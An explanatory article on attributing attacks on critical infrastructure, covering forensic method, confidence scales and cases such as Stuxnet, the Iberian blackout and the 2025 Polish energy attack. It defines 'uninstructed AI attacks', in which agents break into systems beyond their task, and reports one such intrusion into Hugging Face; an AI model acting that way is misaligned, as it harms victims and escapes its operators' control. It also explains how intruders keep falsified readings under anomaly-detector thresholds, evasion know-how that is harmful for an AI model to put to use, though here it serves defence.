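# Attributing attacks on critical infrastructure to states, non-state actors or autonomous AI

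## What attribution involves

Attribution is a reasoned judgment, made with a stated level of confidence, about who carried out an attack and who is responsible for it. Attackers who target critical infrastructure (power grids, water works, pipelines and other systems a country cannot go long without) often reach the physical equipment through the computers that run it. A cyber-physical incident is an event in which the failure or manipulation of computers changes a physical process. These incidents include both attacks and breakdowns.

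The best-known deliberate case is Stuxnet, malicious code discovered in 2010 that had wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility. In 2016 a unit of Russian military intelligence blacked out part of Kyiv with code that analysts call CRASHOVERRIDE. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) also describes an Iranian attack on an Israeli municipal water plant in early 2020, after which Israel attacked the computers that administer one of Iran's ports. A government that retaliates like this has already decided who attacked it. If it is wrong, it punishes a bystander. The details of a correct attribution also matter, because the right response depends on the culprit.

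### From the office to the pump

A water plant that supplies a small town might have one pump that lifts water from a well into a tank and another that doses it with chlorine. The office computers that staff use for e-mail and billing make up the plant's information technology (IT) network. The computers and devices that monitor and control the pumps are its operational technology (OT).

A float in the tank is the sensor that measures the water level. The pump is an actuator, a machine that changes something in the process. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, connects the two. Its program here might simply start the pump when the level falls below two metres and stop it at four. An operator watches the level on a screen and can change either figure from there. A database called the data historian stores whichever readings, commands and operator changes the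 plant has chosen to keep, and an investigator will want to see it early. There is often a link between the office and the pumps, because the billing department wants flow figures and a contractor wants to log in from home, although ideally there would be none.

Attackers use that link. Cary and Cebul describe an intruder who first breaks into the IT network, moves towards the OT, and then uses what he has learned to build an attack on the process. He can command the pump directly or rewrite the PLC's rules. He can also leave the PLC alone and falsify its input. Given a false reading of one metre, a working PLC keeps the pump running while water pours over the rim. Since the operator might notice, the intruder also has to shut down the screen or fill it with normal-looking values. He cannot reach safeguards that have no network connection, such as an overflow pipe.

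In the end, the town sees only an overflowing tank, and a float stuck at the one-metre mark would have caused the same overflow.

### The questions an investigation answers

An investigator at the plant has five things to find out:

1. Was it an attack?
2. Which machines and tools did the attacker use?
3. Which people or AI agents acted? (An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes a series of actions with software tools.)
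4. Who directed them?
5. Which organisation or state is responsible?

Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* treats the first question as one to answer before attribution in the usual sense can begin. A computer may misbehave because its program has a flaw or its user gave it the wrong input, so investigators must first conclude that someone meant harm. Lin then separates three things that "who is responsible?" can mean: a machine, the person who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. The list divides the last of these in two because who gave an order is a question of fact, while who must answer for it also depends on law and policy.

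Lin's hypothetical case shows how little the answer to one attribution question reveals about the next. Someone takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from the Arkansas computer of Karen, who is 84. An intruder has compromised her computer from another one in Greece. The person at that keyboard is George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group. Sergey, who heads the group, is a close friend of Ivan, a senior operative in Russia's security service, the FSB. They had dinner two weeks earlier. They did not discuss hacking, but Ivan mentioned that some activity at a Defense Department facility in San Francisco was causing him problems.

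Even though we know every fact in the story, we could trace the attack to America, Greece, China or Russia, depending on which question we ask. A real investigator would know far less. Karen's internet provider may have deleted its records, or may share one IP address among many customers. An address in Greece under George's name does not prove that George was typing, and his passport does not reliably show who employs him. Even with a full transcript of the dinner, investigators could disagree about whether Ivan ordered the attack, hinted at it or merely complained about work.

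### The candidate causes

Seven explanations for the overflowing tank deserve a place on the investigator's list.

| Cause | Definition | At the water plant |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Equipment, software or staff fail, and nobody intends harm | The float sticks, or an operator types 40 metres instead of 4 |
| Criminal | People attack for gain, usually money | A gang locks the operator's screen and demands payment |
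| Activist | People attack to advance a political or social cause | A group floods the site and posts a screenshot |
| State organ | A body that is part of a government attacks | A military intelligence unit rewrites the PLC's program |
| State proxy | A group outside the government attacks on a state's behalf | A hacking firm does the same under contract to a ministry |
| AI-run attack | AI agents carry out most of the steps towards a goal set by people | A gang tells its agents to extort small utilities, and the agents find the plant and break in |
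| Uninstructed AI attack | AI agents attack although no person ordered or authorised it | An agent with some other task breaks into the plant because the data there would help |

Older lists of attackers do not include AI. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) uses the Canadian government's six kinds of attacker: states, criminals, activists, terrorists, thrill seekers and insiders. He warns that these categories overlap. Some states shelter criminal gangs and may steer them, and some gangs employ moonlighting state hackers. It can also be hard to separate insider attacks from accidents, since well-meaning employees do damage too.

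AI-run attacks overlap with the other categories in a different way, because "AI-run" describes how an attack was carried out, while "criminal" and "state organ" identify whose purpose it served. An investigator who establishes that AI agents broke into a plant therefore still has to find out whether a gang, an army or someone else gave them the goal.

AI involvement is also a matter of degree. At the low end, a person asks a chatbot to polish a deceptive e-mail and does everything else by hand. Further along, a model does one specialised job. Cary and Cebul describe a model that learns from a plant's data how to generate convincing false sensor readings. In more automated attacks, agents do the scouting and the break-in while a person picks the targets and approves each stage. The label "AI-run" fits only when agents do most of the work, and reasonable people will disagree about borderline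 cases.

Automation does not by itself remove human responsibility. CRASHOVERRIDE guessed the names of devices on the Ukrainian power company's network and attacked those it found, so no operator had to pick out each device in advance. The officers who launched it were just as responsible for the attack. Saying that an AI carried out an attack may therefore identify only the tool, not the people responsible for using it.

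An uninstructed attack is harder to attribute because nobody ordered it, so the fourth question has no answer. One such attack happened in July 2026, when agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The fifth question still applies to uninstructed attacks, because some organisation built the agents and some organisation, perhaps a different one, set them running.

### From an insoluble problem to a graded judgment

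For years many specialists doubted that anyone could answer such questions. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) argued that "attribution is what states make of it", meaning that the result depends on the skill, time and political will a government invests. That investment depends largely on the damage done, so a breach that breaks nothing obvious may get no serious investigation. The paper also challenged three common assumptions, which it called limited rather than wrong: that the design of the internet makes attribution nearly intractable, that a case is either solved or ends at a forged address, and that evidence needs little interpretation once found.

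Their Q Model divides the work into three levels. The tactical level covers how the intrusion worked. The operational level covers the attack's overall design and the attacker's profile. The strategic level covers who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow at the higher levels, because log files can show how an intruder got in but rarely why. The model doesn't prescribe a fixed sequence, and the order of the five questions above is also more logical than chronological. An intelligence service, for example, may hear of an operation before any alarm goes off on the victim's network.

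Investigators narrow the uncertainty at the top mostly with evidence from outside the network. MOONLIGHT MAZE was a series of intrusions into the Pentagon, NASA and other American institutions that came to light in 1998. Investigators supplemented the digital traces with intercepted communications and human sources, and even checked old overhead imagery of suspect buildings for signs of recently installed communications equipment. The combined evidence let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

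Private analysts can also sometimes find strong evidence of who is behind an intrusion. In 2014 a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike used registration data to link an intruder's nickname, "cpyy", to a man called Chen Ping. He then found Chen's online photo album, which had a folder named "office". Details in the pictures led him to a building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a unit of the Chinese military.

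Rid and Buchanan concluded that attribution had been succeeding for a long time. That conclusion calls for some caution, because their evidence came mostly from reports that security companies had chosen to publish, and companies seldom publish reports on cases they failed to solve. They also observe that the most convincing published evidence generally exists because an operator made a mistake or overlooked the traces he was leaving. Kuehn (2023) likewise notes that investigators rarely catch attackers in the act and must reason from the traces left behind. Some of these traces reflect human habits. One group of Chinese military hackers set their servers to go quiet at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time, but an AI agent doesn't need such breaks.

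The graded view has still held up better than the one it replaced, mainly because it fits the mixed results of investigations, which are firm about the tools, fairly firm about the group, and tentative about the government behind it.

### Technical, legal and political attribution

Attribution can mean different things to an engineer, a judge and a foreign minister. Technical attribution links an intrusion to machines and tools, and often to a cluster, which is a set of intrusions that analysts group by shared tools, infrastructure or habits. Legal attribution applies a rule, which in a criminal court is whether the evidence proves that the defendant committed the offence, and in international law is whether the conduct counts as the state's own. Political attribution is a government's decision to hold someone responsible, and it becomes public attribution if the government announces it.

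Chinese army Unit 61398 was the subject of two of these. In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant published a detailed forensic report on the unit's operations, and fifteen months later the US Department of Justice indicted five of its members. The indictment named people and described the losses of six victims, but it contained less forensic detail than Mandiant's report, as Rid and Buchanan point out. As an example of minimal political attribution, they cite remarks made in October 2012 by the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, who described an attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco and, a few paragraphs later, mentioned Iran's efforts in cyberspace. He offered no evidence of a link, but the international press took his remarks as an accusation.

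Standards of proof also differ. Intelligence assessments do not follow the rules of evidence that bind a court, as Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* points out, so a government can believe and act on a judgment that no prosecutor could prove. Outsiders often cannot tell how confident the government is. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that the government statements it examined mentioned technical evidence only occasionally and rarely gave a level of confidence or likelihood.

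### Low, medium and high confidence

Where a level does appear, it usually follows American intelligence practice, which uses separate scales for likelihood and confidence. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, ties each likelihood phrase to a range in its *Analytic Standards* (2015): "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" 80 to 95, and "almost certainly" 95 to 99. Confidence depends on how much source material the analysts have, how good it is and how well the reasoning holds together. ODNI forbids its analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

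A careful report on the water plant might therefore read: "The contractor probably carried out the attack. We have medium confidence in this judgment because the evidence comes mainly from one server."

ODNI's standards do not define the three confidence levels, but working definitions exist. According to *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, high confidence generally requires good information from multiple sources, most or all of them trustworthy, and little or no conflict among them. The security firm Sophos also looks for few assumptions and a low potential for deception. High confidence does not mean certainty. Medium confidence, which many agencies call "moderate", means that the information is credible and plausible but is not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence.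 Low confidence usually means that the sources are fragmentary or doubtful.

Agencies do not apply these words uniformly. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), based on information up to April 2019, reports that most US agencies agreed on the three confidence levels but not on the criteria for them, and that analysts seemed to default to "moderate". It also argues that the likelihood and confidence scales are not fully independent. "Almost certainly" with low confidence makes little sense, because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty. The likelihood scale is also best suited to forecasts, whereas attribution explains something that has already happened. Once the tank has overflowed, "80 per cent" can only describe how strongly the analyst believes in one explanation.

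It also matters which of the five questions a confidence level applies to. Suppose an analyst gives each answer a 90 per cent chance of being right, provided the answers before it are right. The chance that all five are right is then 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or about 59 per cent, so five "very likely" answers produce a conclusion near the bottom of the "likely" range. In real cases, the answers don't always depend on one another in this way. An intercepted order can establish who directed an attack while the method of entry is still unknown, and Rid and Buchanan distrust formulas that make such judgments seem more precise than they are. But the calculation explains how a firm can be sure of the malware while a government still hesitates to name a state.

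## Telling an attack from a fault or an error

Engineers usually answer the first of the five questions, whether there was an attack at all. They have to do this while the town has no water, and the quickest ways to restore the supply destroy much of the evidence.

### The first hours

At the water plant, safety comes before evidence. An operator switches the pump to manual and stops the overflow, and someone unplugs the outside link to cut off any intruder who is still connected. These steps don't require turning off the PLC, and it should stay on because its volatile memory loses its contents when the power goes off. That memory may hold timer values, recent fault messages and "forced" inputs, which are values that someone has told the PLC to use instead of a sensor's reading. Before any restart, the investigator photographs the screen, notes the position of the key switch that permits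 or blocks program changes, and copies the running program and the memory.

She then compares the running program with a copy she trusts. After attackers interfered with PLCs at American water utilities in July 2026, the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency advised utilities to make this comparison both with the manufacturer's checking tools and by eye (*Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers*, 2026). One victim had noticed that its ladder logic, the diagram-like language in which engineers program many PLCs, did not match across several sites, and reported modified program files.

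A trusted copy can be hard to find. A recent backup may already contain the intruder's changes. The contractor's original from ten years ago will probably differ from the running program because people adjust pumps and forget to file the new version. An investigator who finds a difference still has to establish who made the change and why.

Next she puts every record on one clock. The data historian, the office firewall and the contractor's remote-access service each stamp events with their own time, and cheap clocks drift. Suppose the historian shows the pump starting at 02:14 and the remote-access log shows the contractor's account logging in at 02:17. If the historian's clock runs five minutes slow, the pump really started at 02:19, two minutes after the login, so the login could have caused it. She can find the error by checking each clock against her own, or by looking for an event that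 several devices recorded, such as a dip in the mains voltage.

Larger plants may also have event recorders, which record to the millisecond when a breaker opens, and network captures, which are copies of messages sent between machines. A capture can show whether a "start pump" command crossed the network and which machine sent it.

Once she has a timeline, she can test the rival explanations by checking what each predicts. A float that stuck once may stick again when she lifts it. If an operator typed 40 metres instead of 4, the historian may have recorded the change under his name, during his shift. If an intruder rewrote the PLC's program, the running copy should differ from the trusted one, and he must have had some way in. Finding an intruder is not enough, because criminal malware on the billing computer and a stuck float can occur on the same night. She also needs evidence that connects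 the break-in to the pump.

Small utilities usually lack many of these records. If there is a historian, it may keep only hourly averages. The cellular modems that connect remote pumps may keep no logs, which is why the FBI and EPA told utilities to turn logging on. Often nobody captures network traffic, and the only copy of the PLC's program may be on a contractor's laptop.

Restoring service then destroys some of the existing evidence. Restarting the PLC clears its volatile memory, and loading a backup overwrites the altered program. The FBI and EPA also recommend reimaging (wiping and reinstalling) any other device that the attackers seem to have reached. This is sound advice for getting a plant running safely, but reimaging erases the intruder's tools and the login history unless someone copies the disk first.

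### Residuals and cumulative sums

Software can raise an alarm long before the tank overflows if it has a model of how the level ought to move. From the last reading and the flows in and out, the model predicts the next reading. The residual, r, is the gap between the predicted and the actual reading. One large residual means little, because ripples and electrical noise also cause them. A common method therefore adds them up:

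S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − d)

Here k counts the minutes, S starts at zero, |r(k)| is the size of the residual whatever its sign, and d is an allowance for ordinary noise. The "max" stops S from going below zero, so small residuals during a quiet night cannot hide a later problem. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold T.

Suppose the model expects a steady level, but the reading falls by 2 cm every minute. With d = 0.5 and T = 6, S grows by 1.5 a minute, reaching 6 at minute 4 and 7.5 at minute 5. The alarm comes at minute 5, when S first exceeds T. A higher T would reduce false alarms but delay real ones.

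An intruder who knows the settings can stay below them. If he adds another 0.5 cm to the error in the level reading each minute, the residual equals d, and S stays at zero if we ignore noise. After 6 hours and 40 minutes the reading is wrong by two metres, which is the distance between the levels at which this pump starts and stops.

The alarm also can't reveal its own cause. All four of the following produce the same falling reading, the same residuals and the same alarm at minute 5:

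| Cause | Water in the tank | Signal on the sensor's wire | Reading on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Drifting sensor | Steady | Falls | Falls |
| Intruder falsifies the reading inside the PLC | Steady | Steady | Falls |
| Intruder opens a drain valve | Falls | Falls | Falls |

When a sensor reports that a tank has lost water, an investigator can check the real level with a tape measure. If the reading is false, a voltmeter on the sensor's wire can show whether the sensor is bad or the reading went wrong further along, where either an intruder or a programming mistake could be the cause. If the water is really gone, measuring it won't show whether the tank leaked or a valve was opened, so the investigator has to examine the valve and find out who or what commanded it.

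Researchers have tested such detectors on small working plants. The best-known is the Secure Water Treatment testbed in Singapore, where they recorded seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks. In *Anomaly Detection in Cyber Physical Systems Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), Goh and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the testbed's sensor readings, then used cumulative sums of the differences between predicted and actual readings to detect anomalies. They detected most of the attacks they tried, with few false alarms, and could identify the sensor under attack.

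Later work gives reasons to discount good test results. Many papers credit a detector with catching a whole attack if it flags any moment of it. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2022) showed that under this rule, a detector that assigns anomaly scores at random can rival the best published methods.

Localisation, or working out which sensor or actuator the attacker manipulated, is also difficult. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-Based ICS Anomaly Detection*, compared the leading methods on attacks from several datasets and found that they did worse than earlier papers had suggested. The methods were inaccurate when the alarm came immediately or long after the attack began, and they performed poorly on equipment that has only a few settings, such as a pump that is either on or off. Combining several methods improved the results.

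The Singapore recordings label each moment as either normal or under attack, with no category for faults such as a leak or a worn bearing. A good score on them therefore shows that a detector can recognise unusual behaviour, but not that it can tell an attack from a fault.

### Stuxnet and the false picture

A detector of this kind depends on accurate sensor readings, and Stuxnet falsified them. Ralph Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) describes an early version that closed valves to raise the pressure inside the centrifuges at Natanz. It first recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values, then replayed them in a loop throughout the attack. The operators saw a healthy plant, and the controller's own safety program did not intervene because it received the same values. A cumulative sum calculated from those values would probably have stayed near zero.

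Stuxnet also hid its changes to the PLCs. It infected the computers that engineers used to program them, and when an engineer used one to read a PLC's program, Stuxnet removed its own code from the result. The result would have matched a trusted copy. An investigator should therefore read the PLC with a clean laptop rather than the plant's own workstation.

This is also why she wants measurements that do not pass through the PLC. A dial gauge shows the pressure to anyone who walks up to it, and a separate electricity meter shows whether a pump is running, whatever the screen shows. To fool someone who checks these, an attacker would have to falsify them too, and he can't reach a dial gauge through a network. Replay can also leave a trace. Real sensors are noisy, so 21 seconds of readings that repeat exactly are suspicious, though the repetition is visible only if the historian stores the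 readings in enough detail. None of these checks identifies who falsified the readings.

### Four mistaken or unproven alarms

In November 2011 a pump burned out at Curran-Gardner, a small water district near Springfield, Illinois. On 10 November a state intelligence centre reported that someone using a Russian internet address had broken into the control system and turned it on and off until the pump failed. Staff had noticed minor glitches for two or three months without suspecting a break-in, according to WaterWorld's *SCADA hack blamed for pump failure* (2011). In The Christian Science Monitor's *Cyberattack on Illinois water utility may confirm Stuxnet warnings*, one specialist said this was arguably the first time foreign attackers had damaged American infrastructure.

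ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, heard of the claim on 16 November. It sent people to the plant, where they worked with the FBI to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect logs. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), dated 23 November, rejected the claim 13 days after it was made, citing no evidence of an intrusion and no malicious or unauthorised traffic from Russia. In December, ICS-CERT (2011) reported that an independent inspector had attributed the failure to mechanical problems that developed over time.

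Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped to set up the control system, told *Wired* that the Russian address came from his own login while he was on holiday in Russia that June. The pump broke five months later, and one phone call to Mimlitz would have explained the address.

The best-known reported attack on an American water plant, at Oldsmar, Florida, may have been an operator's mistake. On 5 February 2021 an operator reported that someone had taken control of his mouse and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that plants add in small doses to make water less acidic, from 100 parts per million to 11,100. He changed it back at once. Three days later the county sheriff announced an intrusion at a press conference. In 2023 Al Braithwaite, who had been the city manager, said that the employee had probably made the change himself by mistake. The FBI said only that it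 had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. Braithwaite's account is plausible, but a former official's recollection is weaker evidence than a complete record of remote sessions would have been.

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The next day José Luis Calama, a judge at Spain's National High Court, opened an investigation because the cause was unknown and cyberterrorism was one of the possibilities (Audiencia Nacional order, 2025). On the same day the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, said that its preliminary analysis had ruled out an incident at its control centre, as Clark and Weise (2025) reported in *Spanish grid operator rules out cyberattack for causing blackout*. This did not rule out an incident at the control centres and power stations that other companies run.

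After the blackout, the Spanish government set one group to look for an attack and another to work out what had happened to the grid. More than 75 people in six teams searched for an attack, covering the grid operator, the other control centres and the generating plants. After 49 days the Government of Spain (2025) announced that the teams had found no evidence that a cyberattack caused the blackout, but had found security weaknesses that attackers might exploit in future. The Government of Spain's *Informe no confidencial Comité de análisis 28A* explains that the companies supplied their data voluntarily and that some of the information never arrived.

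The court also drew on a police review of 8,028 recordings and 1,296 e-mails from Red Eléctrica, which found no mention of an intrusion, according to El Cronista's *El juez archiva la causa del apagón eléctrico de abril de 2025*, and on inspections of control centres by several agencies. Calama shelved the case on 12 January 2026, as Orain reported in *The National High Court has shelved the blackout case* (2026), more than eight months after he opened it. The dismissal was provisional, according to Ara's *Causes of the power outage*.

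A failed search for an intruder is stronger evidence against an attack when a fault or error explains the event well. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published such an explanation on 20 March 2026, almost 11 months after the blackout. According to its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the voltage in Spain rose too fast for the grid's controls. Generators can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current system without doing useful work. Many renewable plants in Spain did not adjust their absorption when the voltage changed, and some conventional plants did not control voltage as well as the rules required. Staff had to switch on other voltage-lowering equipment by hand and ran out of time.

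Generators disconnect when the voltage gets too high, and each one that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which pushed the voltage up further. Starting at 12:32:57, three groups of disconnections removed about 2,000 megawatts in 20 seconds. By 12:33:21, the lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected.

The account still has gaps. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not establish why some generators had tripped, because their owners had no fault recordings. The panel also had trouble putting events in order, because not all of the data was accurately synchronised. These gaps leave individual disconnections unexplained, but they give little support to the idea of an attack. The chain reaction can be explained without one, and a large search found no trace of one.

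The American outages of November 2026 raised suspicion mainly because they came so close together. Microsoft's e-mail services failed on 12 November. The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide for more than four hours. United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase had trouble on 16 November, as did Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) on 17 November. The head of a hosting company told Fox 5 Atlanta that attackers flooding systems with requests could be responsible (*FAA ground stop, bank outages spark concern despite White House denial*).

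The FAA's network was in fact flooded with 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to IBTimes UK's *NSA's Classified Communications Network Goes Down*. But investigators traced the likely sources to two of the FAA's own sites, and at one of them a contractor was working on a new router. The traffic settled after some of the network's links were disabled, as Sözcü's *Dev kriz çözülemiyor* reports. As with the falling tank level, a faulty router and an attacker can produce similar graphs. In this case, the location and timing of the work pointed to the router.

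The other organisations gave their own explanations. Chase blamed a software bug. According to Hürriyet Daily News, in *Chase, United restore services after technical outages* (2026), other banks' transactions could be delayed if they involved Chase, which helps explain why customers of several banks complained at once. Microsoft blamed a network upgrade, and the NSA said its network had degraded during scheduled maintenance.

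On 18 November, five days after the flights stopped, officials told Congress that the outages were not attacks. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, described them as separate failures "associated with maintenance and technical changes", according to Hindustan Times's *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*. The FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, said there was no sign of malicious activity. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin put his confidence at 98 per cent, according to Fox 5 DC's *Top security officials face tough questions over widespread tech outages*. On the American intelligence scale, that would count as "almost certainly". This was an unusually strong judgment after so few days, especially as the transport secretary was still saying that the precise root cause of the FAA's failure was unknown.

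Critics thought the coincidence was too great. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official account and report by 1 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). Ari Schwartz, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Fox 5 DC that companies were using AI to find flaws in their software and then breaking their systems by installing the fixes too quickly. If he is right, some of the failures shared a cause and could cluster without an attacker coordinating them. His explanation may not cover all of them, since the FAA's trouble began with work to replace old copper wiring. Vasant Dhar, a data science professor at New York University, complained to ABC News, in *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, that the public had received only "little bits of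 information". The official account is more likely, because the known details fit maintenance errors and nobody has produced evidence of an intruder, but outsiders had far less evidence to check it against than they had in Spain.

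## Linking an attack to a known group

After confirming that a plant was attacked, investigators look for similar earlier attacks. A good match to a known group can save months of work, because analysts may already have evidence about who runs that group. Attackers read the same published reports as the analysts, and sometimes try to use them to fake a match.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

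On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms, attackers struck about 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national computer emergency teams, compared the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*.

At each farm, the attackers got in through a firewall that accepted remote logins from the internet with only a password. They used factory-set passwords to reach the controllers that the grid company uses to monitor the site. They loaded corrupted firmware (built-in software) onto some controllers, which made them reboot endlessly, and deleted every file on others. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid company lost contact with them. CERT Polska found that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid.

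Dragos, an industrial security firm that worked on the response, said the attackers had disabled key equipment beyond repair, The Hacker News reported. At the large heat and power plant, the attackers tried to run a wiper (malware that destroys data), but security software blocked it.

No customer lost heat or power, but the attackers interrupted production at one plant. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes a second, smaller heat and power plant, where the attackers stopped the PLCs and shut down a steam turbine. The staff first blamed a contractor's engineers, who were doing maintenance at the time, and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other sites. The operators quickly restarted the turbine by resetting the PLCs and reloading their programs, which also erased their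 logs.

### What can go into a match

Analysts compare six kinds of evidence. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to forge, although each kind has some forms that are easy to forge and others that are hard.

| Evidence | Cheap to forge | Expensive to forge |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The creation date stored in a file | Months of activity that follow one country's working week |
| Malware code | Foreign words, file names, published code | Code that only one group possesses |
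| Choice of victims | One attack on a typical target | Years of attacks that serve one government's interests |
| Servers and domains | A server rented from the same hosting company | Control of machines that the group used before |
| Habits of work | Commands copied from a published report | The same routines and mistakes throughout a long intrusion |
| Intercepts and human sources | A planted rumour | Orders in a channel that the attackers believe is private |

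The Polish case includes examples of most of these. The dates inside the wiper files suggest that the attackers built one version on 26 December and two more on the afternoon of the attack, less than an hour apart. CERT Polska warned that anyone can forge such dates, but these fit the order of events. The attackers also connected to the smaller plant's PLCs on Christmas Day, which might suggest that they came from a country that celebrates Christmas in January, or that they knew Polish engineers would be at home.

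Small mistakes in malware can help identify who wrote it. The main wiper, DynoWiper, skips a list of folders while it destroys files, and its programmer left a space out of one folder's name. Finding the same mistake in an older wiper would have suggested a link, but analysts have since published it, so anyone can now copy it. CERT Polska thought a language model had probably written most of a second wiper, LazyWiper, and judged it useless for attribution.

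An internet address that leads to a server in Russia is weak evidence of who was using the server. The attackers sent some traffic through a server used by a children's programming school in Vladivostok. ESET, a security firm that studied the wiper, thought the attackers had probably hijacked it.

The attackers' habits were more helpful, at least for linking the sites to one another. At the farms and the smaller plant, the attackers reset the devices that connect older equipment to the network, changed the passwords, and gave the devices an unreachable address. This shared routine suggests that the same team or the same script was involved at each site.

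Intercepts and human sources come last in the table because forging them usually requires deceiving an intelligence service about its own source. They are also the hardest evidence for outsiders to check.

Analysts need evidence that is both hard to fake and rare among the other suspects. The attackers certainly used Rubeus, a program for attacking Windows logins, but it is publicly available, so many groups could use it.

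### The Diamond Model and clusters

Many analysts organise this evidence with the Diamond Model, which Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz set out in *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (2013). In each event, an adversary uses a capability (a tool or technique) over some infrastructure (servers, domains or accounts) against a victim. These four elements are the corners of the diamond, and analysts add details such as the time and the result. They usually start out knowing the victim and parts of the capability and infrastructure, but not the adversary.

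Analysts fill gaps in the Diamond Model by pivoting, which means using a known corner to search for an unknown one. The same DynoWiper program turned up at the large heat plant and on a control computer at a renewable site, so the capability linked the two victims. Attackers had also used one hijacked server to log in to several organisations and to run DynoWiper directly, so the infrastructure linked those victims. Pivots can also fail. Most copies of DynoWiper contained a file path from the computer used to build them, but CERT Polska found no other public sample with the same path.

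When enough events share features, analysts treat them as a cluster. They have to decide which features matter and how much overlap is enough, and there is no natural dividing line. If they add an unrelated event by mistake, its tools and servers become part of the cluster's profile, and they may then add more unrelated events that match those.

Firms also see different parts of the same activity, and each names the part it sees. An antivirus company sees files on its customers' computers, while a maker of network equipment sees more of the traffic between them. Cisco calls one cluster Static Tundra, while CrowdStrike calls it Berserk Bear, Microsoft calls it Ghost Blizzard and Symantec calls it Dragonfly. The Hacker News (2026) lists several more names for it and reports an assessed link to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service.

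The different names do not always cover exactly the same intrusions, and one firm can track two groups where another tracks one. Many firms use the name Sandworm for the group behind the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016. Dragos says its cluster ELECTRUM overlaps with Sandworm. Dragos also tracks KAMACITE, which overlaps with Sandworm too and specialises in getting into networks, after which ELECTRUM does the damage.

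A cluster also does not have to match a government office. The EU has accused Centre 16 of directing several groups, including Turla, according to Help Net Security's *EU and UK blacklist Russia's cyber operators over efforts to destabilize Europe* (2026). Separate groups may also pass victims to one another. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* (2026) warns that this complicates attribution, because the group that does the damage may have left no trace of breaking in.

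### Two answers for Poland

In January, ESET (2026) was among the first to name a group, attributing the wiper attack to Sandworm with medium confidence. Western governments and many analysts place Sandworm in Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. In *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities*, Dragos (2026) named ELECTRUM with moderate confidence.

ESET later gave its reasons for linking DynoWiper to Sandworm. DynoWiper resembled ZOV, a wiper that ESET attributes to Sandworm with high confidence. Both skip certain folders and treat small files differently from large ones. The attackers spread DynoWiper through Group Policy, a Windows feature for managing an organisation's computers centrally, as Sandworm often does. Sandworm had also attacked energy companies before and spied on Polish ones. ESET knew of no other group that had recently used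 wipers against targets in the EU.

These are reasonable clues, but some are general. A programmer might well decide independently to overwrite only parts of large files because it is faster. The cutoff between small and large files also differs greatly, at 16 bytes in DynoWiper and 4,098 bytes in ZOV. The scripts that spread the two programs did similar things but shared little code.

ESET also listed evidence against attributing the attack to Sandworm. Sandworm's earlier operations in Poland were mostly covert, and in 2022 it disguised destruction as ransomware, but the attackers of December 2025 did not try to hide what they were doing. ESET had not seen how they got in. It noted that another group might have done the early work, because in 2025 it had confirmed a case in which a group called UAC-0099 broke into Ukrainian targets and then gave Sandworm access.

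CERT Polska instead started from the hijacked servers and Cisco routers that the attackers had worked through. It used commercial records of internet traffic to find more hijacked devices with almost identical characteristics. It then compared the pattern with published descriptions of the networks that various groups use to hide, and consulted security firms. The pattern largely matched Static Tundra's, so CERT Polska's report points to a different Russian cluster, one linked to the FSB rather than the GRU.

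Static Tundra had long shown an interest in energy companies, but no public report had ever tied it to a destructive attack. Groups can change what they do, so this is only mild evidence against attributing the attack to Static Tundra.

The Record described CERT Polska as disputing the Sandworm attribution, but CERT Polska's report is more cautious. The team found DynoWiper's resemblance to earlier Sandworm wipers too weak to support an attribution, and said it could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part at all.

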